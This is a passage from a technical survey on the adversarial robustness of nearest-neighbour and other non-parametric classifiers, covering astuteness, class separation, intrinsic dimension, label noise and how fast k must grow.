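*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* gives an example in which this target is worthless. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and eta oscillates around 1/2 in waves of length r/2. The printed formula, eta(x) = 1/2 + sin(4πx/r), goes above 1 and below 0, so the sine needs a factor of 1/2 to make eta a probability. With this correction, the Bayes-optimal classifier follows the waves and is right about 82 per cent of the time. But any input has a full wave within distance r, so the attacker can always reach a point where the classifier predicts the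 other label, and its astuteness is zero. A rule that predicts 1 everywhere is right only half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its astuteness is 1/2.

In this example, the strict interiors are empty for every choice of p and Delta, so Theorem 3.3 gives no guarantee. If k grows while k/n tends to zero, k-NN agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier at almost all inputs. With enough data, it therefore also predicts both labels within r of every input, and its astuteness falls to zero. The same happens to any other method whose accuracy converges to the Bayes-optimal level.

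The same conflict arises when eta does not oscillate. On the line with eta(x) = x, the Bayes-optimal classifier has an astuteness of 1 - (1/2 + r)² for r up to 1/2, while a constant rule has an astuteness of 1/2 at every radius. Beyond r = 0.21, the constant rule is more astute. The conflict depends on how large the attack radius is compared with the distance over which eta moves away from 1/2.

A single small exception can have the same effect. Suppose that eta is 0.9 along the whole line except in a pocket of width 0.001 in the middle, where it is 0.4. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts 0 in the pocket, which gains almost no accuracy but makes a fifth of the inputs vulnerable to an attacker with r = 0.1. Its astuteness is about 0.72, while a classifier that always predicts 1 has an astuteness of 0.90. A k-NN classifier with 501 neighbours and 10,000 training points would almost certainly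 predict 1 everywhere, because the other neighbours would outvote the ten or so points in the pocket. So k-NN can be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, and in this case converging to it would lower k-NN's astuteness.

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* instead adopts the classifier of maximum astuteness at radius r, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019. To construct it, one chooses two sets of inputs more than 2r apart, one to label 1 and the other to label 0. The sets are chosen to maximise the probability that a test example falls in one of them and has that set's label. The classifier then extends each label to everything within r of its set, and inputs in the space between the sets count as failures. In the example with the waves, leaving such a space loses more astuteness than following the waves can gain, so the best rules are constant. When the interval contains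 a whole number of waves, always predicting 0 does as well as always predicting 1, so the optimum need not be unique.

A drawback of this target is that it uses one r, fixed in advance, for all inputs. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri illustrate the problem with a class that has one cluster close to the other class and another far from it. A large r reduces accuracy in the near cluster, while a small r gives the far cluster less protection than the data would allow.

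## Data density and dimension decide how far the neighbours reach

Whether the k nearest neighbours still have the right label after an attack depends on the distance to the k-th neighbour, which varies with the density of the data around the input.

### The probability radius

A ball around x that holds a fraction k/n of the data distribution contains k of the n training points on average. The k-th nearest training point therefore lies at about the radius of that ball, which is the probability radius for p = k/n. For a fixed x, the fraction of the distribution that lies closer than the k-th neighbour has a mean of k/(n + 1) and a standard deviation of roughly √k/n, whatever the shape of the data, as long as no two distances are tied. With n = 10,000 and k = 100, the mean is about 1 per cent and the standard deviation about 0.1 percentage points.

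Wang and colleagues bound the share at every position at once in their Lemma A.7. With high probability, it differs from k/n by at most a constant times (d log n + √(k d log n))/n, plus a small term for the chance of failure. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, ignoring the constant, the bound is about 60 per cent of k/n when k = 100 and about 10 per cent when k = 2,000.

The density of the data near x determines how large a ball around x must be to hold this share. If the density is roughly a constant f, a ball of radius s holds a share of about f × V × s^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The k-th neighbour is therefore at a distance of about (k/(n f V))^(1/d). For 10,000 points spread evenly over a square of side 1, the hundredth neighbour is about 0.056 away. Where the density is a sixteenth of that, it is about 0.23 away, four times as far. In 100 dimensions, the same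 drop in density increases the distance by less than 3 per cent.

An attacker may also move an input x to a point where there are no data. If the nearest data are at distance s from that point, every voter is at least s away, so the ball that contains the voters has radius at least s. An input in a dense cluster can therefore fall outside the strict interior if the attacker can move it to a point far from any data.

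### How a thin class limits k

If a class occupies a region that holds a share p of the data, and all training points outside that region have the other label, the class has about np training points. When k exceeds 2np, these points cannot form a majority of the k neighbours anywhere, so the classifier never predicts their class. For n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, this happens above k = 200. The same effect occurred in the five-point example at the start, where two points with label 1 could not form a majority of five.

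The thin class loses robustness well before it disappears. Suppose that 9,900 training points with label 0 lie evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, and 100 points with label 1 lie evenly between 2 and 3. With k = 101, the label whose 51st-closest point is nearer wins the vote. Counting from the gap between the classes, the 51st point is at about 0.995 in the dense class and about 2.5 in the thin class. The prediction changes halfway between them, at about 1.75.

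| k | Where the prediction changes | Robustness radius at 1 (dense class) | Robustness radius at 2 (thin class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 199 | 1.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 201 | nowhere | infinite | none, because the prediction is wrong |

Raising k moves the boundary towards the thin class, which makes the dense class more robust and the thin class less so. Accuracy stays at 100 per cent until k passes 200, and then falls only to 99 per cent. Overall astuteness also barely changes. At r = 0.3, raising k from 1 to 101 lowers it by about 0.05 percentage points, although it makes 5 per cent of the thin class vulnerable. Anyone who cares about a rare class therefore has to measure astuteness for that class separately.

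The limit of 200 is an average, because the number of training points from the thin class varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 10. The class disappears less than 1 per cent of the time with k = 151 and more than 99 per cent of the time with k = 251.

A class that is common overall can also face this limit. If half of all data have label 1 but lie in 50 separate islands, each holding 1 per cent of the data and surrounded by label 0, a vote of many more than 200 neighbours will consist mostly of the surrounding label 0 points. Outvoting an island does real harm if its labels are certain. But in the earlier example with a narrow pocket where eta dips to 0.4, outvoting the pocket raised astuteness, because its labels were nearly evenly split and predicting them gained little.

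Noise, however, requires k to be large. The guarantee for growing k applies to a region only if all k voters come from it, so k can be at most about np, half the number at which the class disappears. In the plane, with 10,000 training points and a margin Delta of 0.1, about 1,970 neighbours were enough to make every vote reliable. A region needs about a fifth of the data to supply that many. If it has only 1 per cent, k can be at most 100, and the same calculation requires a margin of 0.44, so fewer than 6 per cent of the labels can be wrong.

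More data eases this conflict, because np grows in proportion to n while the number of neighbours needed to cope with noise grows only with the logarithm of n. With a million training points in the plane and the same margin of 0.1, about 2,890 neighbours are enough, and a region with 0.3 per cent of the data contains that many.

### The density condition of the modified 1-NN

The modified 1-NN of Wang and colleagues removes doubtful training points, then gives each input the label of the nearest remaining point. It checks the 3 log(2n/δ)/Delta² nearest neighbours of each training point, where δ is again a small probability of failure. It counts a point as reliable if a clear majority of these neighbours share its label, and if the same label has a clear majority among the neighbours of every other training point within r. It keeps all reliable points and as many others as it can without leaving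 two points with different labels within r of each other.

Theorem 4.2 gives a guarantee for inputs that meet two conditions. They must lie in the strict interior for the slightly larger attack radius r + τ, where τ is a small distance that one can choose. And the ball of radius τ around the input must hold a share of the data of at least

(2C/n) × (d log n + log(1/δ)),

where C is a constant. For these inputs, the paper states a robustness radius of at least r - 2τ.

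The density condition ensures that a reliable training point lies within τ of the input. For one fixed ball, a probability mass of 4.6/n is enough to reduce the chance that it contains no training point to about 1 per cent. The theorem covers all suitable inputs at once, so the condition includes d log n, as in the earlier arguments that count balls.

For data spread evenly over the unit square, and ignoring the constants and the δ term, the condition allows τ to be as small as 0.024 with 10,000 training points and 0.003 with a million. In the ten-dimensional unit cube, τ has to be about 0.57 with 10,000 points and 0.37 with a million, even ignoring that balls of this radius extend outside the cube. The guaranteed radius r - 2τ is then positive only for attacks larger than the distances between most classes. The theorem can therefore help with high-dimensional data only if the data concentrate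 near a set of much lower dimension.

The stated radius is also too large. The cleaning step leaves points with different labels more than r apart, but a 1-NN prediction changes halfway between such points. If a correctly labelled point lies within τ of x, the remaining points with the other label are more than r - τ from x. Half the difference between these distances is r/2 - τ, which is the largest radius the argument supports.

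The guaranteed radius of r - 2τ can be too large. Suppose all inputs between 0 and 0.5 have label 1 and all inputs between 0.5 and 1 have label 0. The right half holds 60 per cent of the data and the left half holds the rest, each spread evenly. For r = 0.1, the algorithm loses the fewest points if it keeps everything on the right and removes the points between 0.4 and 0.5. The prediction then changes at 0.45. With τ = 0.01 and enough data, the theorem covers inputs up to almost 0.39 and gives them a radius of 0.08, but the true radius near 0.39 is about 0.06. Running the cleaning step with 2r instead of r would fix this and guarantee a radius of r - τ, though for a smaller set of inputs.

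The final prediction uses one neighbour, but the limit on k applies again in the cleaning step. For n = 10,000, Delta = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the algorithm uses about 3,660 neighbours per training point, so the guarantee applies only to regions that hold more than a third of the data. The algorithm can do better than its guarantee. On the line with the thin class, those 3,660 neighbours would give all 100 points of that class the wrong label, so the algorithm would mark none of them as reliable. It would still keep them for any r below 1, because no point with label 0 lies that close, and its predictions would change at 1.5, as with plain 1-NN.

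### Local intrinsic dimension

The number of coordinates is often a poor predictor of how distances between data points behave. Photographs of one object from all angles, for example, may have millions of pixels but vary in only a few ways. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, by Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017), relates the fragility of 1-NN to a local measure of dimension that depends only on distances.

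Let F(s) be the share of the data distribution within distance s of an input. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) at distance s is s × F'(s)/F(s), and the LID of the input itself is the limit of this as s goes to zero. Increasing a small distance by 1 per cent raises the share of data within it by about 2 per cent if the LID is 2, as on a flat sheet, and by more than 60 per cent if the LID is 50. A large LID therefore means that the nearest and tenth-nearest neighbours are almost the same distance from the input.

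The main theorem, which Amsaleg and colleagues' 2016 report of the same title gives in full, considers an attacker who moves a test input straight towards a chosen target. The target starts at the distance within which one expects k sample points. As n grows with k fixed, it becomes the expected nearest neighbour if the attacker covers a share of the distance just above

1 - (2k)^(-2/LID),

provided that this share is below one half. The theorem also assumes that the LID varies continuously around the input. For a target that starts as the tenth neighbour, the formula gives 26 per cent of the distance at an LID of 20, 11 per cent at 50 and 6 per cent at 100.

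Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, moved from class labels to search, where a system returns the stored items closest to a query. They found that the amount of change needed to alter the ranking depends on LID in the same way. Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, reports their bound on this change as 1 - (b/a)^(1/LID) for moving an item from rank a to rank b. At an LID of 50, moving an item from tenth to first would take a change of 4.5 per cent of the distance.

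Furon, a co-author of that article, disputes that this amount guarantees success. He assumes that the distances from the query to the stored points are independent draws from one distribution, and that its cumulative distribution function behaves like a power of the distance near zero, with the LID as the exponent. With many stored points, the share of the distance required for a move from rank a to rank b approaches 1 - B^(1/LID), where B is a random number between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution with parameters b and a - b. For a move from tenth to first, a change equal to the earlier bound succeeds with probability 0.9^9, or 39 per cent, whatever the LID. At an LID of 50, success in 95 per cent of cases takes a change of almost 10 per cent. The earlier bound therefore describes a typical case, though the required change still depends on the LID.

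Furon compared this prediction with six collections of 50,000 to a billion vectors, most of them features that neural networks computed from images or web documents. The estimated LID was often above 30 for two image collections with 2,048 coordinates per vector, and often below 5 for three collections with about 100 coordinates. Moving the hundredth neighbour to first place takes about 14 per cent of the distance at an LID of 30 and 60 per cent at an LID of 5.

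The predicted distribution fitted the measurements closely in most cases. For three of the billion-vector collections, it underestimated the changes attackers would need when the target was first place. Furon suspects that near-duplicates or true matches of the query are much closer to it than everything else, which breaks the assumption of a single distribution.

These percentages come from Furon's basic case, which moves a stored item towards the query. An attacker on a k-NN classifier moves the query instead, which also changes its distance to all the other points. In high dimensions this makes little difference. For the move from tenth to first at an LID of 50, the figure changes from 4.5 to 4.4 per cent if the directions from the query to the different points are assumed to be perpendicular to each other. Furon also points out that an attacker who can alter only an image has to find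 one that produces the desired features, and such an image may not exist.

### Covering a surface with training points

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) start from how labels are arranged, which the work on LID above leaves out. They assume that each class lies on its own m-dimensional surface in a much higher-dimensional space, that the surfaces don't touch, and that every label is certain. The attacker can start at any point on a surface and move up to ε in any direction, including off the surface.

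Let g be the smallest distance between surfaces of different classes. (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use half of this distance, which they call the reach of the decision axis.) A training set is a δ-cover if every point of every surface has a training point of its own class within distance δ. Here δ is a distance and no longer a probability. Their Theorem 3 states that 1-NN classifies everything within ε of the surfaces correctly if

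δ ≤ g - 2ε.

In the proof, an attacked input lies at most ε from its own class's surface, so some training point of the right class is at most ε + δ away. Training points of other classes are at least g - ε away. The nearest training point therefore belongs to the right class if ε + δ < g - ε, which gives the condition δ < g - 2ε.

The same argument extends to larger k. If every point of a surface has (k + 1)/2 training points of its own class within δ, they win the vote at every attacked input. On the line with the thin class, g is 1 and the 51st point of that class lies about 0.5 from its edge, so the condition with k = 101 guarantees robustness up to about 0.25, which matches the table. On a flat surface of m dimensions with evenly spread data, the required δ grows like k^(1/m), so on a two-dimensional sheet it is about seven times as large for k = 101 as for k = 1.

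The size of the cover depends on the dimension of the surface, not on that of the surrounding space. Moving perpendicular to a flat surface increases the squared distances to all its training points by the same amount, so the points keep their order by distance, however many perpendicular directions exist. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with two flat squares of side 20, placed 2 apart. A grid of 450 training points is a 1-cover of both squares together, 1,682 points give a 0.5-cover and 6,498 a 0.25-cover. Halving δ takes about four times as many points, and these counts are the same in 3 dimensions and in 500.

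They compare 1-NN with a learner guaranteed to be right only within g/2 of each training point, an idealised form of adversarial training (training a classifier on attacked versions of its training data). On flat surfaces like these, such a learner needs at least 2^(m/2) times as many training points as 1-NN. For ε = 0.5, the factor is 2.7 in two dimensions and 135 in ten. The comparison assumes the worst about the learner beyond that distance, and a real network may well do better.

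In the two-squares experiment, 1-NN made no errors at any attack size tested, even with 450 points. This is weaker support for the theorem than it seems. If both squares carry the same grid, as the description suggests, the 1-NN boundary is exactly the plane halfway between them, no matter how coarse the grid is. The result then comes from the alignment of the grids and can't be used to judge whether a sample is dense enough.

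Real training sets are drawn at random rather than laid out on a grid, so they need more points to form a cover. Suppose we divide one of the squares into 841 small cells whose diagonals are shorter than 1. The training points form a 1-cover of the square if every cell contains at least one of them. When the points are spread evenly at random, about 9,500 are enough to fill every cell with 99 per cent probability, compared with 225 on the grid. If the data are ten times sparser in one part of the square than in the rest, roughly ten times as many points are needed. The density condition of Theorem 4.2 similarly ensures that every suitable input has a close neighbour among the random training points.

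### Where the two accounts agree

Tiny moves can change which point is nearest, according to the work on LID, but 1-NN is safe from moves of almost half the gap between the classes, according to the work on covers. Both results can hold for the same data, because the prediction doesn't change if the new nearest neighbour has the same label as the old one.

The relevant result depends on how the labels are arranged. If 20 per cent of labels are wrong in every region, the nearest wrong label is on average the fifth neighbour at any sample size. This fits the setting of Amsaleg and colleagues, who hold the rank fixed while n grows. At an LID of 30, an attacker typically has to cover about 5 per cent of the distance to that point, and that distance shrinks as data are added. If a gap separates the classes, the number of training points closer than the nearest point of the other class grows in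 proportion to n, so the theorem for a fixed rank no longer applies. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), the follow-up by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, likewise describes their result for cases where labels are certain as complementary to the collapse of robustness that Wang and colleagues proved for cases where labels are uncertain.

In both accounts, the dimension m of the data matters more than the number of coordinates, but the accounts rest on different assumptions about sample size. A cover guarantees robustness, but the number of training points it needs grows exponentially with m. For a surface four times as wide as δ in each direction, the grid construction takes 8 points if m = 2 and about 100 million if m = 10. Without a cover, the nearest training point of the right class may be barely closer than the nearest point of another class, in which case a small move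 can change the label even though the classes lie far apart.

Moving an input off the surface also raises its LID. At height h above a flat surface of m dimensions, with data spread evenly around the point below, the LID at distance s is m × s²/(s² - h²). For a five-dimensional surface and a height of nine tenths of s, this is about 26. The neighbours of an attacked input can therefore be almost equally far away even when the data have few dimensions. This is harmless if the neighbours all belong to one class, but if they include points of another class, a small further step parallel to the surface may change the vote.

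## Separated classes, wrong labels and when one neighbour is enough

One neighbour is enough when a gap separates the classes, every label is right and the sample is large enough. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove this in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* for r-separated distributions, where inputs labelled 0 and inputs labelled 1 lie in separate regions more than 2r apart. No point is then within r of both classes, so some classifier has an astuteness of 1 at radius r.

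By their Corollary 14, k-NN approaches this ideal if k/n tends to zero, meaning that its astuteness at every radius below r tends to 1 as the sample grows. Since k need not grow, this includes 1-NN. The radius has to stay below r because the regions may be barely more than 2r apart, and on a finite sample the prediction does not change exactly in the middle of the gap.

The proof covers almost all of the data with finitely many balls of some small radius γ, each with a positive share of the distribution. These balls stay fixed as n grows, so the number of training points in each grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds k. Suppose an attacker moves an input x from one of the balls by at most r - 3γ. The training points in that ball are at most 2γ from x, so at least k training points lie within r - γ of the attacked input. Every point of the other class is more than 2r from x, and therefore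 more than r + 3γ from the attacked input, so all k nearest neighbours have the right label.

The argument that a fixed k loses its robustness under label noise relied on similar balls, but here the balls near x contain only one label, so more data cannot help the attacker.

The condition on k/n ensures that k eventually falls below the limit at which a thin class disappears. Corollary 14 does not give the required n, which depends on how quickly training points cover the regions of the two classes.

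### Local methods that fail despite the gap

Corollary 14 follows from Theorem 12, a more general result about methods in which training points vote with weights that depend on their positions but not their labels. The theorem's condition involves two distances, a < b, and an attacker who can move a random input by up to a. For each point the attacker can reach, the training points more than b away have some total weight. If the expected value of the largest such total tends to zero for every a < b, the method reaches full astuteness on r-separated data, again at every radius below r.

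Stone's 1977 theorem on accuracy has a similar condition, but that condition applies only at the random input. The difference matters because an attacker can move an input into the gap between the classes, where no data fall.

A histogram classifier fails there. It divides the space into cells, keeps splitting any cell that holds more than k training points, and takes a majority vote within each cell. Empty cells get a default label, say 0. Suppose half the data have label 1 and are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, and the other half have label 0 and are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The gap is 0.25 wide, so the distribution is 0.1-separated. Repeated halving of the interval from 0 to 1 produces a cell from 0.25 to 0.5, which stays empty at every sample size and so gets the default label 0. An attacker with r = 0.1 can push every input between 0.15 and 0.25 into this cell. These inputs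 make up a fifth of the data, so the astuteness is 0.8 although the accuracy tends to 1.

A default label of 1 would only move the problem to the inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, and the astuteness would be 0.9. The 1-NN boundary approaches 0.375, the middle of the gap, where it is safe for both classes.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's other example is a kernel classifier, in which every training point votes with a weight that falls with distance. The example does not work as printed, because the weights never fall below 96 per cent of their maximum and the classifier is not even accurate. It does work with weights of one over the distance. Suppose 10 per cent of the data sit at -1 with label 0 and 90 per cent at 1 with label 1. The classifier is right at both positions. At a distance t from -1 towards 1, the votes are in the ratio 0.1/t to 0.9/(2 - t), so the prediction changes at t = 0.2, far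 from the midpoint at t = 1. At r = 0.3, the astuteness is only 0.9. Weights that fall faster than any power of the distance, such as Gaussian ones, satisfy Theorem 12 if the kernel's width tends to zero.

Where the classes are not separated, adversarial pruning deletes as few training points as possible so that any two remaining points with different labels are more than 2r apart.

### Measured distances between classes

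Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gap between classes in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house-number digits from street photographs) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes). They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances. The last column applies Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's condition for 1-NN, which subtracts twice the attack radius from the gap. The condition also holds for this distance, because its proof uses only the triangle inequality.

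| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Own-class distance that guarantees 1-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.537 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.150 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.032 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.170 |

Yang and colleagues first removed 3 of the 73,257 training images in SVHN: both copies of an image labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another image with a clearly wrong label. In Restricted ImageNet, they ignored three images that each appeared twice with different labels, and two very noisy ones. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between classes would be zero in both datasets.

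After these removals, every distance is more than twice the usual attack radius, so the samples are r-separated at that radius. Half the smallest training distance is 18 times the attack radius for Restricted ImageNet but only 1.5 times for SVHN.

Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not have to conflict on such data. A classifier built from the full region of each class could assign every input to the nearest region and be right under every attack of radius r. They point out that 1-NN resembles this classifier but matches it only with unlimited data. On a finite sample, guaranteeing that 1-NN is robust also requires training images of the right class nearby. For SVHN, the last column requires every house number to have a training image of the same digit in which no colour value differs by more than about 8 of the 255 steps. Few photographs have such a close copy.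 1-NN can be robust without meeting this condition, but the measured gaps alone are not evidence that it is robust on these datasets.

Separated classes do not even ensure that 1-NN is accurate. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls a dataset misaligned if some example lies closer to another class than to the rest of its own. For example, an unusual picture of a dog might be 0.3 from the nearest cat and 0.5 from the nearest other dog. The classes are still well separated compared with the usual attack radius, but 1-NN labels the dog a cat without any attack.

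### A separated sample from an unseparated distribution

A sample can have a gap between classes even when the distribution has none, especially in high dimensions. Suppose 60,000 images have 784 pixels each, every pixel value is random between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides each label. Eta is then 1/2 everywhere, so the labels are pure noise. Two such images lie within a distance t of each other with probability (2t - t²)^784, which is so small that the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 0.84 apart. The closest such pair in MNIST is only 0.737 apart.

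The smallest distance also depends on how many pairs one compares. In all four datasets, the closest pair of a test and a training example is farther apart than the closest pair of training examples, but there are also fewer test-training pairs. MNIST, for example, has about 0.6 billion of them, compared with 1.8 billion pairs of training images. One would expect this pattern if the minimum keeps falling as the sample grows, though it does not rule out a smaller gap between the classes.

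Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that the distribution is separated. They argue instead that close images of different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets. The MNIST results support this weaker claim, since none of the 10,000 test images lies within 0.2 of a training image with another label. If the test images are random draws, then with 95 per cent confidence at most about 0.03 per cent of new digits lie that close to a differently labelled image in this training set.

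Datasets outside the image domain are less consistently separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measured, for 13 datasets, the share of examples that must be removed to make the rest r-separated with r of at least 0.00001. Eight datasets required no removal. The other five contained examples with nearly identical features but different labels, and required the removal of 3, 12, 17, 21 and 32 per cent of examples. Because the threshold is so low, meeting it shows little more than the absence of near-duplicates with conflicting labels.

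*OCCAM* (2024) reports that images from different classes in the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset are typically a non-zero distance apart in the features computed by several neural networks. We can infer little about attacks from this, since any two different feature vectors are a non-zero distance apart. Also, an attacker changes the image rather than its features, and a small change in the pixels may move the features a long way.

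### What memorised wrong labels cost

*OCCAM* also describes real image datasets as having little or no label noise. But Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they inspected by hand the training images that robustly trained networks had failed to fit. This is consistent with the measured gaps, because a digit 5 labelled 1 passes the separation test as long as no correctly labelled 5 is very close to it, and in 784 dimensions even similar digits can be far apart.

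Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the damage from such labels. It applies to every classifier that interpolates the training data, including 1-NN. Each input has a certain true label, and each training label is flipped independently with probability q. The theorem assumes M balls of radius r/2 that together hold at least a share c₁ of the data. Each must hold at least c₂/M, where c₂ is at most c₁, and contain inputs of only one class. If the number of training points satisfies

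n ≥ (M/(q c₂)) × ln(M/δ),

then with probability at least 1 - δ, an attacker of radius r can cause an error on at least a share c₁ of all inputs.

In the proof, the probability that a given ball contains no mislabelled training point is at most exp(-q c₂ n/M), which is at most δ/M by the condition on n. So with probability at least 1 - δ, every ball contains a mislabelled training point. Any input in a ball is then within r of such a point, where the classifier returns the wrong label.

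Suppose the data form 100 small clusters, each with 1 per cent of the data, a single true label and a radius of r/2. With 5 per cent wrong labels and δ = 0.01, about 18,400 training points are enough to make every input vulnerable. This figure depends on how many balls are needed to cover the data, not on the number of dimensions.

Paleka and Sanyal doubt that real data meet these assumptions, and present evidence against single-class balls in particular. Their theorem, applied earlier to the unit square and MNIST, needs neither assumption but is weaker where both hold. For the 100 clusters, it requires about 158,000 training points and guarantees an error on only a quarter of the inputs.

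Their theorem also applies to any chosen part of the data, so it can show the effect of local density. Suppose that 10 per cent of the data lie in a small cube of side r, the rest are spread thinly over a large space, and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to r. For the whole space, the required sample grows exponentially with the dimension. For the small cube, about 8,500 training points with 5 per cent wrong labels guarantee an error on 2.5 per cent of all inputs, whatever the dimension. If the cube contains only one class, a direct calculation gives a stronger result. With about 920 training points, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one in the cube has a wrong label, which makes every input in the cube vulnerable.

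Memorising wrong labels can cause this damage even when the true classes are separated and accuracy is perfect. Sanyal and colleagues give an example in which all inputs lie on a line, within 1/4 of a whole number, and inputs near the same whole number share a true label. A rule that accepts some training errors can recover the true labels by majority vote, and no attack of radius below 1/4 changes its answers. They also describe a family of rules that can fit every noisy label without losing any accuracy on new inputs. With enough data, any rule in this family that fits all the labels has an error of at least 10 per cent under attack.

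### Spread-out errors and concentrated errors

These lower bounds assume that wrong labels occur at the same rate everywhere. Paleka and Sanyal prove that, for interpolating classifiers, such uniform noise does almost as much harm as an adversary who chooses which labels to flip, given a slightly larger training set and attack radius. In their experiments, human labelling mistakes did less harm than uniform noise at the same rate.

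In the example of the 100 clusters, the effect of label errors depends on both their location and k. If the clusters lie more than 3r apart, an input's neighbours always come from its own cluster as long as k is smaller than the number of training points there. With 18,400 training points, 5 per cent noise means 920 wrong labels.

| Where the 920 wrong labels are | Vulnerable or wrong with k = 1 | Vulnerable or wrong with k = 51 |
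|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all clusters | practically all inputs | none |
| Concentrated in five clusters, where every label is wrong | 5 per cent of inputs | 5 per cent of inputs |

Each cluster has about 184 training points, and when the errors are spread out, about 9 of these have wrong labels. A wrong majority among 51 neighbours needs 26 wrong labels, so the attacker cannot win any vote. When the errors are concentrated, no number of neighbours helps, because every point in the cluster has the wrong label. Spread-out errors are therefore more harmful than concentrated ones for 1-NN, but less harmful when more neighbours vote.

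This safety follows from counting the wrong labels, so it holds in any number of dimensions, but it does not last as the sample grows. Once a cluster has about 520 training points, it contains 26 wrong labels on average. With k still at 51, robustness then depends on whether the mislabelled points lie close enough together to form a majority of some input's 51 nearest neighbours.

A vote also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare but correct one. Sanyal and colleagues found the same limitation in robustly trained neural networks, which failed to fit some mislabelled images but also some unusual images with correct labels. In k-NN, the same effect makes a thin class disappear when k is too large.

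### Many neighbours, one of which decides

Increasing k does not help if the weights let a single neighbour determine the prediction, as in the interpolating weighted rule from *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, by Belkin, Hsu and Mitra. Their accuracy guarantee covers weights equal to the distance raised to the power -s, where 0 < s < d/2 and d is the number of dimensions. If eta has bounded slope, the best rate comes from k of order n^(2/(2 + d)), the same as for the plain average of k labels.

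To compare the two rules under attack, take 10,000 training points spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every true label is 1, but 20 per cent of the recorded labels are wrong in both the training and test data. The earlier count of possible votes on a line implies that a plain vote with k = 101 predicts 1 everywhere with a probability of at least 7,999 in 8,000. When it does, its astuteness is 80 per cent at every radius.

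The same 101 neighbours can instead vote with a weight of one over the fourth root of their distance from the input. They all lie within about 0.005 of the input, and a single wrong neighbour typically outweighs the rest only when the input is within about 10^-10 of it. The regions with wrong predictions cover about one part in two million of the line, so accuracy hardly changes. But the nearest wrong label is on average 0.00025 away, and an attacker who knows the training set can move the input exactly onto it. At r = 0.01, about 40 wrong labels are within reach of a typical input, and astuteness is practically zero.

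The guarantee for the plain vote does not extend to distance-weighted voting because it relies on a finite number of different votes. A weighted result can change as the attacker moves the input closer to one of the k neighbours, even if the neighbours stay the same.

If the weights grow only like the logarithm of one over the distance, the chance of a wrong vote at a fixed input in the interior of a class falls exponentially with k, as it does for the plain vote. But the weighted vote still returns the wrong label at every mislabelled training point.

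Belkin, Hsu and Mitra also study a rule that joins the training points into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates the labels linearly between the corners. If one corner has a wrong label in d dimensions, 1-NN errs on roughly 1/d of the shape and the linear rule on about 1/2^d. In ten dimensions, those fractions are about a tenth and a thousandth. Under suitable conditions, the linear rule's error without attack comes exponentially close to the Bayes error as the dimension grows. But every wrong corner keeps a small region of wrong predictions around it, which an attacker can still target.

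As in Peng and Yang's regression result, the spacing of the training points determines how small a damaging attack can be. For 10,000 training points spread evenly over the unit square with 20 per cent wrong labels, the typical spacing is 0.01. Away from the edges, the share of inputs with a wrongly labelled point within distance r is 0.6 per cent at r = 0.001, 15 per cent at 0.005, 47 per cent at 0.01 and 92 per cent at 0.02. The weighted rule is vulnerable at every input that has such a point within distance r, but a plain vote of 493 neighbours, which was enough in the plane even with 30 per cent wrong labels, would almost certainly not be vulnerable at any of them.

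## The log n threshold for k

For any fixed k, noisy labels eventually make the vote fail as the sample grows, so k has to grow too. Wang and colleagues left open how fast. In 2021, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that k has to grow faster than log n, and that any such growth is enough if k/n tends to zero. They define success without a fixed attack radius.

### A target that adapts to the data

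Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri extend the Bayes-optimal classifier to places without data by giving each point there the label of the nearest part of the distribution. The extended classifier is as accurate as the original because the two agree wherever data occur. Its boundary runs through the middle of a gap between two classes.

They then define a region around each input in which it should be protected. For an input x with eta(x) above 1/2, the region consists of all points that are closer to x than to any part of the distribution where eta is 1/2 or less. The definition for the other label mirrors this, and an input with eta exactly 1/2 gets a region that contains only itself. A parameter kappa, between 0 and 1, shrinks the regions by requiring a point's distance to x to be less than kappa times its distance to the opposing part.

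If the nearest opposing part is at distance t from x, the region extends towards it by kappa × t/(1 + kappa). This distance is a third of t for kappa = 0.5, 47 per cent for kappa = 0.9, and almost half when kappa is close to 1. The region can extend much further in other directions.

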